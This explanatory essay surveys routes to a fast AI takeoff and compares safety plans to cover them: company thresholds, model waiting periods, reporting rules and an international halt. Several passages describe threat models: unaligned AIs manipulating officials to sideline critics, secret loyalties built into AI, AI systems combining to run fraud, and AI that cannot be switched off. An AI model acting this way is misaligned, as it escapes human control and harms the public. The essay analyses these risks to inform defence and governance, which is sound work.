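Bostrom's worry about pauses was that hardware and algorithms would keep improving, so AI could leap ahead afterwards. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Against "argument from overhang risk"* guesses that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power, which is a fourfold gain each year. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, companies could use both gains in their first large training run:

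4³ × 3³ = 64 × 27 = 1,728

This is probably more than three ordinary years of hardware progress would bring, since the guess is based on a comparison of two graphics cards. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead, the combined gain would be about 76-fold.

For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a precedent. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, while engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years, though not quite to the old trend line. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so even this example may be weak evidence about an industry as large as AI.

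A full rebound might be rare, partly because governments seldom repeal a ban completely. American scientists halted all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, but replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. A ban also drives away investors and students, and if AI companies bought fewer chips, chipmakers would have less reason to improve them.

*Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for a restriction on AI development to lead to a sudden jump in progress. The restriction has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it, and companies must be able to catch up instead of resuming at the old pace. Catching up is hard without practice, because a very large training run goes better if a company has done a fairly large one the year before. If companies recovered half of the progress they had missed, a two-year pause would end in a jump of one year's progress. A government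 could avoid that jump by raising its limit gradually.

Even if a pause did lead to a rebound, the pause would be counterproductive only if the rebound was fast enough to cancel the time gained. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that it isn't obvious the rebound would be that fast.

This route should give the clearest warning of any, because the date a pause ends is usually public. A government could also restore the limit if the first results were alarming, but only until companies had published the new models or a rival country had refused to stop again.

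### One missing idea

A single insight can have a large effect even if everything else improves slowly. Suppose a job has ten steps, and AI gets nine of them right 99% of the time but always fails the tenth. It never completes the job. If a new method brings the last step up to 99%, the chance of completing the whole job rises from zero to

0.99^10 ≈ 90%

Yudkowsky came to think that "you don't even need self-improvement" to get a jump of this general kind. His evidence, in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used no records of human games and reached a superhuman level in three days. Over about two years, Go programs had gone from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human player. People had made these improvements by simplifying the design.

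He has since come to see this as less alarming in one way, because if people can build human-level AI without self-improvement, they might have a while to work with it before an intelligence explosion starts.

Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise without waiting for the outside world, but learning medicine would require patients. Yudkowsky replies that Go took people centuries to learn too, and asks anyone who thinks the rest of the world is harder for AI to state that assumption so that others can test it. The simulations of slow physical tests give the assumption some support, but much of the work people do on computers doesn't have to wait for such tests.

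In *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), researchers at AI Impacts examined nearly forty technological trends and found ten events that each clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at the previous pace. Five of these events show how varied the causes were.

| Event | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Time to send a short message | More than a week | Hours |
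| Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached | About 1 mile | 25 miles |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Speed of the fastest liner | About four times as fast |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power compared with the same weight of TNT | About 2 times | About 4,500 times |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York | 14 hours | 24 minutes |

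About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers had picked many of them because someone suspected a jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate investigation, suggests a rate of about 4 in 50 technologies and cautions that even this may be too high. In Grace's data, an average trend had about a 0.1% chance of a jump this large in any year, or roughly 1% in a decade.

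Sudden jumps were far more common in features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to its overall value. Nuclear weapons were an enormous leap in explosive power per pound, but not clearly in explosive power per dollar. Similarly, an AI's score on one test might jump while its usefulness rises steadily.

The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no substantial jump, but two trends are too few to settle much, and neither measured general ability. Fifteen of the study's trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace thinks this pattern needs checking, but if it holds, a jump could begin a period of faster progress rather than be a one-off gain.

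Some jumps can be predicted well in advance. Anyone tracking rockets in the 1950s could have seen that they would soon cross an ocean, and do it far faster than a plane. Nuclear weapons were harder to anticipate, because by the time physicists understood that they were possible, it was already worth building them on a huge scale. In the ten-step job, testers who checked each step would know that AI was one idea away from doing all of it, but not when someone would have the idea. Once many people know the idea, laws can't remove that knowledge.

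### Existing ability, suddenly everywhere

A transition can be abrupt even if AI itself gets no better. Suppose AI can already do a range of office jobs that pay between $20 and $50 an hour, but costs $150 an hour to run. Nobody uses it. If its price falls threefold a year, it reaches $50 after one year and undercuts the best-paid workers. It reaches $20 only

ln(50 ÷ 20) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.83 years

later, or about ten months. In under a year, employers would go from having no financial reason to replace these workers to having a reason to replace all of them, although the price fell smoothly throughout. If the jobs made up a large part of the economy, output could leap without an earlier slow doubling, which would make the takeoff fast by Christiano's test.

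Transatlantic flight followed a similar pattern. Planes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't shorten the crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. The record crossing time then fell suddenly, reflecting years of gradual improvement in speed.

The ten months are only illustrative, because MacAskill and Moorhouse give the threefold rate for training. Most employers would also take longer, since they would have to reorganise the work, check that the AI was reliable and perhaps wait for a regulator. During the covid pandemic, a key meeting on authorising a vaccine in the United States took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. People would also have years of notice if the AI were very expensive at first. One of Kokotajlo's scenarios has a system that costs $10,000 an hour.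 At the threefold rate, its cost would take nearly five years to fall to $50 an hour.

Armed forces might move faster, because each side fears that the other will act first. Kokotajlo describes a cold war in which the superpowers keep most of the best AI research to themselves. Economic growth would look normal because the technology wouldn't be for sale, but in a crisis the superpowers could put much of it into use within weeks. This scenario rests on argument alone, though governments have kept weapons secret before.

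MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate how such a crisis might affect decisions by imagining the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to choose his response. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that having to decide within even 24 hours would have led to a much riskier choice.

Published prices would give good warning of commercial deployment, but secret military deployment might come with no warning. Employers could reverse commercial deployment by rehiring people, but only until the old skills were lost. A country that unilaterally withdrew its military systems would be exposed to a rival that kept them, so both sides might keep their systems even if they would prefer that neither had them.

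### Abilities that no single system has

Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence in his 2005 talk, including an internet that becomes intelligent as a whole and very large numbers of small devices working together. Most of the works he cited for these two were science fiction. (He also listed better tools for human thought, which he hoped would help researchers keep up with events.)

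A modern version might involve one system that finds weaknesses in software, another that writes convincing emails and a third that manages payments. Together they might run a large fraud that none of them could run alone. Testers who examine each system separately would miss this, and they couldn't check every combination, because a thousand systems form 499,500 pairs and far more groups of three.

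Optical cables are a loose parallel. AI Impacts found that progress stalled before one generation of the technology because three changes had to work together, then sped up unusually once they did. This shows that progress can stall until the right changes are combined and then come quickly, but the engineers were looking for that combination. Nobody has shown that a crowd of ordinary AI systems would become superintelligent by accident.

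One result is slight evidence against AI systems combining to take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent the same requests to 24 language models twice, once from a person and once from a user who claimed to be an AI agent. When the request was for help in taking power from someone else, the odds of refusal were roughly twice as high for the user who claimed to be an agent. An agent that didn't say it was one would presumably avoid this extra caution.

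A transition by this route could be very hard to reverse because there might be no single owner to contact or machine to switch off. If hospitals and banks relied on the same connected services, stopping the dangerous activity could mean stopping their work too.

### Seizing power with few people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without needing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A head of state could replace human staff with AI loyal only to that leader. People at an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later buys. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design and strategy until nobody could stop them.

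AI would also make a plot easier to hide by reducing the number of people involved. If a coup needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. With 20 people, it is about 82%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why replacing most of the conspirators could matter more than making the remaining ones cleverer.

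Refusals by the AI itself might restore some of the lost protection. Martorell and colleagues found that models refused 23.6% of requests to help a user gain power at someone else's expense, and 41.3% when a whole society would lose power. Across all requests that shift power, the models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a plotter could choose a compliant model. The user's existing power had no detectable effect on how often models refused requests to take power from others, although people planning a coup often hold high office.

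Each request was a single message that didn't specify how the user would take power, and the test recorded whether a model helped, not whether the help would have worked. The results are therefore evidence about one safeguard, not about how likely a coup is. Martorell and colleagues describe existing work on people who use AI to seek power as "largely theoretical".

A government that replaced its army with robots would give years of warning, but a secret loyalty might give none until the day of the coup. Once a ruler had an automated army and administration, citizens might never get another chance to remove the regime.

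An unaligned AI might not need a coup if, as Kokotajlo suggests, it could get officials to ignore its critics. When he wrote, those critics were mostly a small group of researchers who wrote blog posts. Several unaligned AIs might compete with one another and still share an interest in sidelining this group, much as European empires conquered other peoples while fighting among themselves. A company that dismissed the risks could do the same damage by using its latest model to win the public argument, even if the model had no goals of its own.

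Kokotajlo presents these only as possibilities. The opposition is harder to ignore now that the head of Anthropic is among those calling for coordination on the pace of progress. Outsiders would struggle to recognise the process, because an unfair defeat in a policy debate can look much like a fair one. The process would become irreversible if the AI grew too powerful to control before its critics regained their influence.

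### Persuasion that damages public judgement

Kokotajlo's example of a public divided by AI persuasion depends on AI being extremely persuasive, and there is now good experimental evidence that it can be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated.

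| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and the best of them could win £1,000. Even so, no person's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

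The number of conversations an AI can hold could matter more than its advantage over a human in each one. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes. At that length, a canvasser who talked for seven hours a day would hold 30 conversations and need 91 years to reach a million people. A company running enough copies of an AI could hold a million such conversations in a day.

The claim that AI persuasion would ruin public judgement still rests on argument rather than evidence. Participants had agreed to a conversation with one persuader, while voters hear from rival campaigns that could all use AI. The AI seemed to be persuasive because it supplied more information, which might leave people better informed if the information was true. Changing someone's view of a policy is also different from destroying their ability to weigh evidence.

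Surveys would probably detect a large change in opinion, but they couldn't easily separate manipulation from honest persuasion. The harm would be permanent only if the point of no return came before the public recovered. Restrictions on chatbots might help prevent the damage. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human writing speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. But a million chatbots under the same limits would still reach far more people than 43 debaters could.

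## Which routes safety plans cover

Most safeguards work against only some routes, so planners have to choose which routes to cover first. Limiting chatbots to human typing speed might protect voters, but it would not slow automated AI research. A coup plotted with last year's model would not show up in regular reports on software efficiency, though those reports might reveal an intelligence explosion.

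Researchers disagree about which routes to plan for. Some would concentrate on automated AI research, which they consider the most likely route and the easiest to measure. Others want measures that keep people's options open whatever the route. MIRI wants governments to halt development before any route becomes possible. Some sceptics think slow experiments and other bottlenecks make most of this planning premature.

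### The case for watching automated research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for concentrating on automated research. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Davidson and Eth, who had estimated *r* in earlier work. They all wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Pachocki and Clark have inside knowledge of the evidence, but their employers have a commercial interest in how governments respond to it.

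Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a "dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress" that compresses years of advances into months or less. This definition is about speed, so it would apply whether one company pulled ahead or ten advanced together, and whether or not people could undo the result. They admit it is hard to say exactly when an explosion has begun.

Their main evidence is a set of estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, but the 90% range for two of the fields includes values below 1. On average, the estimates imply that each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, the pace would increase tenfold in about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation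 leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the authors consider an explosion far from certain.

They are more confident that governments should prepare. They write that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close," because progress would outpace ordinary policymaking and some safeguards take years to build. Governments would therefore have to design responses beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

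They first propose making companies' internal AI research more visible to outsiders. Companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss the start of an explosion. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this research or don't specify what companies should measure. Governments could require reports on how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. The spending figures would allow much better estimates of *r*. Independent auditors could also work inside the companies, as America's nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants.

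To constrain an intelligence explosion, governments could make further development conditional on adequate safeguards, or limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from Chan's research organisation, GovAI, calls the second measure a "speed limit on capabilities growth". Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular research jobs at data centres and to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

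Finally, they want emergency plans for mass unemployment, international crises and loss of control over AI, and war games to practise for an intelligence explosion. Officials would learn to use AI safely in their work so they could respond faster, and citizens would get AI tools to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI.

The best argument for this focus is that the software loop has the shortest delays and the fewest outward signs, but leaves detailed records inside a few companies. A government can ask for those records now, but no comparable records exist for a route that depends on an idea no researcher has had yet.

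### Triggers in company policies

The leading companies already have thresholds for automated research in their safety policies. Anthropic watches for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress and keeps it there. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has High and Critical levels for self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one threshold for accelerating research and another for automating it. The table uses the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's. The last column gives the likely timing relative to a rapid acceleration of research.

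| Trigger | What it measures | When it would fire |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of progress | Speed | After the acceleration begins |
| OpenAI, High: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Ability | Probably before |
| OpenAI, Critical: AI is a superhuman research scientist | Ability | Shortly before, or as it begins |
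| OpenAI, Critical (alternative test): a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months | Speed | Well after |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past | Speed | After |
| Google DeepMind, automation: AI can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Ability | Shortly before, or as it begins |

The figures in Chan and colleagues give a rough idea of how late the speed triggers might be. If AI takes over the research at month 0, the pace after *t* months, compared with the starting pace, is about

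19 ÷ (19 − t)

The pace doubles after nine and a half months. If a company waits three more months to be sure that the increase is sustained, the pace will have almost tripled by the time its trigger fires. After about 15 months the pace is five times what it was at the start, and three months later the formula gives more than twenty times the starting pace. Real limits would probably have slowed progress by then. The companies also compare progress with earlier, slower years, so their triggers would fire sooner. But a trigger that requires several months of proof would still mostly confirm an explosion already under way.

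Ability triggers give earlier warning if testers can measure the ability. Under one such trigger, for hacking, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026. This meant that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI did so before the public release, but a model can do harm while only its developer is using it, as the July attack on Hugging Face showed.

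None of these triggers measures reversibility. A trigger that did might fire when a company could no longer switch off the AIs doing its research and continue the work with people, or when it could no longer be sure that every copy of a model was on the company's own computers. Such a trigger could fire even if progress were slow. The company could test the first condition by switching the AIs off for a week.

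Companies can change these policies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework committed it to halting development at the Critical level for self-improvement until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Someone also has to test whether a model has reached a threshold. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

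### A waiting period between models

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a safeguard that doesn't depend on detecting an explosion. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. In a passage quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, he compares the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

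A simple model shows what the wait would do. Suppose each model has to finish training and waiting before work on the next begins. The number of generations in a year is then

365 ÷ (days of training + days of waiting)

| Training time | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

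A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however short training becomes. It therefore slows research most when the loop would otherwise run fastest, and nobody has to estimate *r*. The 14-day wait has little effect today and would still allow 15 generations a year if training took ten days.

The wait limits the number of steps but not their size. A company might also keep improving one model through further training, so the law would have to define when a revised model counts as a new one. The limit on capability growth suggested by Chan and colleagues would also cover large steps, and it could apply to improvements people made without AI. But regulators would need a measure of capability they can trust.

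OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, have proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. They want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, Pachocki concedes that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that found a much better way of reasoning could therefore make its model far more capable without changing its score. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

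### The 2026 record on stopping

Early in 2026, AI companies seemed to be moving away from promises to pause development. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to do so if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The companies then stopped or delayed some of their work anyway. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a competitive cost. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The same post describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and then to the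 public. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

Anthropic moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by then. Amodei denied that an incident had prompted the decision. Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial". The company is also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety work.

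These cases are good evidence that a leading company can stop for weeks without waiting for a law, but weaker evidence that one would stop during an intelligence explosion. If progress were ten times faster than today, a company that paused for six weeks would lose what now takes 60 weeks to achieve, and its rivals would gain far more by continuing. OpenAI's pauses also followed incidents, and neither company has attributed a pause to its threshold for automated research.

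In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei tried to address the problem of rivals. He called for embedded evaluators, for democratic governments and companies to manage the pace of AI together, and for cooperation with China on safety while America kept its export controls. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Later in September, leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages similar steps but is voluntary. InfoCom reports that Amodei worries a single company could endanger the public by abandoning its voluntary commitments. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals for binding rules have been received coolly outside Anthropic.

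### Keeping options open

The people who want to keep options open would base safety plans on what people could lose, because nobody knows which route will come first. For example, a hospital that keeps its staff trained to work without AI is safer whether the AI fails after an intelligence explosion, a sudden price cut or an attack. The training also helps with some routes that nobody has thought of.

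*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a way to choose among such preparations. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which problems people can leave to aligned superintelligence. They reject the common view that it will solve all other problems if people achieve it, and that nothing else matters if they don't. A problem can wait if it arises after aligned superintelligence is available and can still be solved then. Designing a better battery probably meets both conditions. A coup that comes before aligned superintelligence can't be left to it, and an agreement to share power may no longer be possible by the time it arrives.

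They give three reasons why some opportunities to act close early. First decisions can set precedents, for example on who owns resources in space or what rights digital minds should have. Some solutions need institutions that take years to set up. And a fair agreement is easier to reach behind a "veil of ignorance", while nobody knows who will end up with the most power.

A small calculation shows how the veil can lift. Suppose two countries can either agree to share power equally or compete for all of it. Each values all the power at 10, half of it at 7 and none at 0, since the first half matters more than the second. If *p* is a country's chance of winning, competing is worth

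10p

so each country prefers to share as long as its chance of winning is below 70%. At even odds, both should sign. Once one country has a 90% chance, it would rather compete, and the agreement that both wanted a year earlier is no longer available. These numbers are invented, but they explain why early talks might succeed where later ones fail.

The time lags get worse as technology speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration to living through the past century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, giving many parties access to the best AI, and building AI tools that help groups make decisions. They also want governments to remove rules that would needlessly stop officials from using advanced AI.

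This approach can conflict with other safety measures. Spreading chips and access to AI more widely makes it harder for one group to seize power, but it also gives more people the means to misuse AI and increases the number of parties who would have to be persuaded if the world needed a pause. Checking whether an institution has kept enough options open is also harder than checking whether a company has filed its quarterly report.

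### Halting development

MIRI's plan is to halt advanced AI development before anyone has to detect a route to hard takeoff. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban very large training runs and research that advances towards superintelligence, and would track AI chips to check for cheating. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe. The halt would last until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

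The argument for a halt starts from the first critical try, the first time developers build a system that could defeat humanity. If nobody can tell beforehand which system that will be, a plan that waits for a trigger before halting might stop development one model too late. A halt also works against several routes at once, since an intelligence explosion, a training breakthrough and an arms race all need further development.

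The details show why MIRI would restrict research as well as computing power. It proposes to ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one ten-thousandth of the 10^28 that Davidson and Houlden assume for the first AI that automates research. But if algorithms continued to become three times as efficient each year, the same model would fit under the limit after

ln 10,000 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 8.4 years

An effective ban on research would lengthen this period, but a few people testing an idea are much harder to detect than a warehouse full of chips. MIRI's researchers think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that later advances could weaken it and that the political will doesn't yet exist.

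US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough to Stop Danger of Superintelligence*. A national ban would not stop developers in other countries, which is why MIRI's plan depends on China as well.

Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance, and that even this might fail. These are serious objections to policing research but less convincing objections to controlling chips, since Amodei himself wants Congress to block chip shipments to China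 and China's remote access to data centres. Both measures, like a halt, would depend on governments being able to track hardware.

MIRI's plan also has gaps even if everyone complies. People could still use existing models for persuasion, fraud or a coup. And if the coalition collapsed after several years, AI development could rebound.

### Whether planning is premature

The best argument for waiting is that a rapid catastrophe requires many things to go wrong in a row. Luuk lists the conditions. Someone must build a superintelligence, and it must already have the knowledge it needs or acquire it quickly. It must then turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous and misuse that control, all within a few weeks. If the four steps each had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have a chance of

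0.5^4 ≈ 6%

Rules for such an unlikely chain might slow useful research for years, or target the wrong measure, such as perplexity, before anyone knew which bottlenecks mattered. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) sees a real possibility that the gains from self-improvement will quickly fizzle out. Even Chan and colleagues accept that automation hasn't yet sped up research enough to set off an explosion.

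This argument is strongest against a plan for one route. If there were eight independent routes, each with a 6% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be

1 − 0.94^8 ≈ 39%

The real routes aren't independent, and nobody has measured their probabilities. But doubting each route individually doesn't justify confidence that none of them will happen.

Luuk thinks governments should limit what AI systems may do and what dangerous knowledge they can reach, however intelligent the systems are, because a weak system with access to a weapon can be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one without it. He would also add physical steps to digital processes, such as an approval that no software can give. These limits are useful today, whether or not an intelligence explosion happens.

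The case for waiting is therefore stronger against expensive measures, such as halting all development, than against reporting rules and emergency plans. Company reports could also support the sceptics by showing that bottlenecks are slowing AI progress.

### Routes and plans compared

The table shows how well each of six plans covers each route. "Yes" means the plan has a measure aimed at the route, "partly" means it would help, and "no" means it would do little. These ratings are inferences from what each plan proposes, and they assume that people carry out the plan.

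The company thresholds and Amodei's waiting period are designed for research done by AI, so they leave most other routes uncovered, though his proposed law also includes tests that could catch a dangerous model however it was made. Chan and colleagues focus on software, but their proposed emergency plans and limits on government use of AI would also help in other crises. The plans cover the end of a pause worst, even though its date would be public. A gradually rising limit on capability would help, but the plan that relies most on a long halt could also create the largest rebound.

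| Route | Company thresholds for AI research | Waiting period between models | Reporting, growth limits and emergency plans | Keeping options open | Limits on access and knowledge | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI improves AI software | Yes, but some fire late | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| AI improves or produces chips | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
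| People find a much better method | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| A pause ends | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No, and it could cause a rebound |
| Existing AI suddenly spreads | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Ordinary systems combine | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| A small group seizes power | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI persuasion damages public judgement | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
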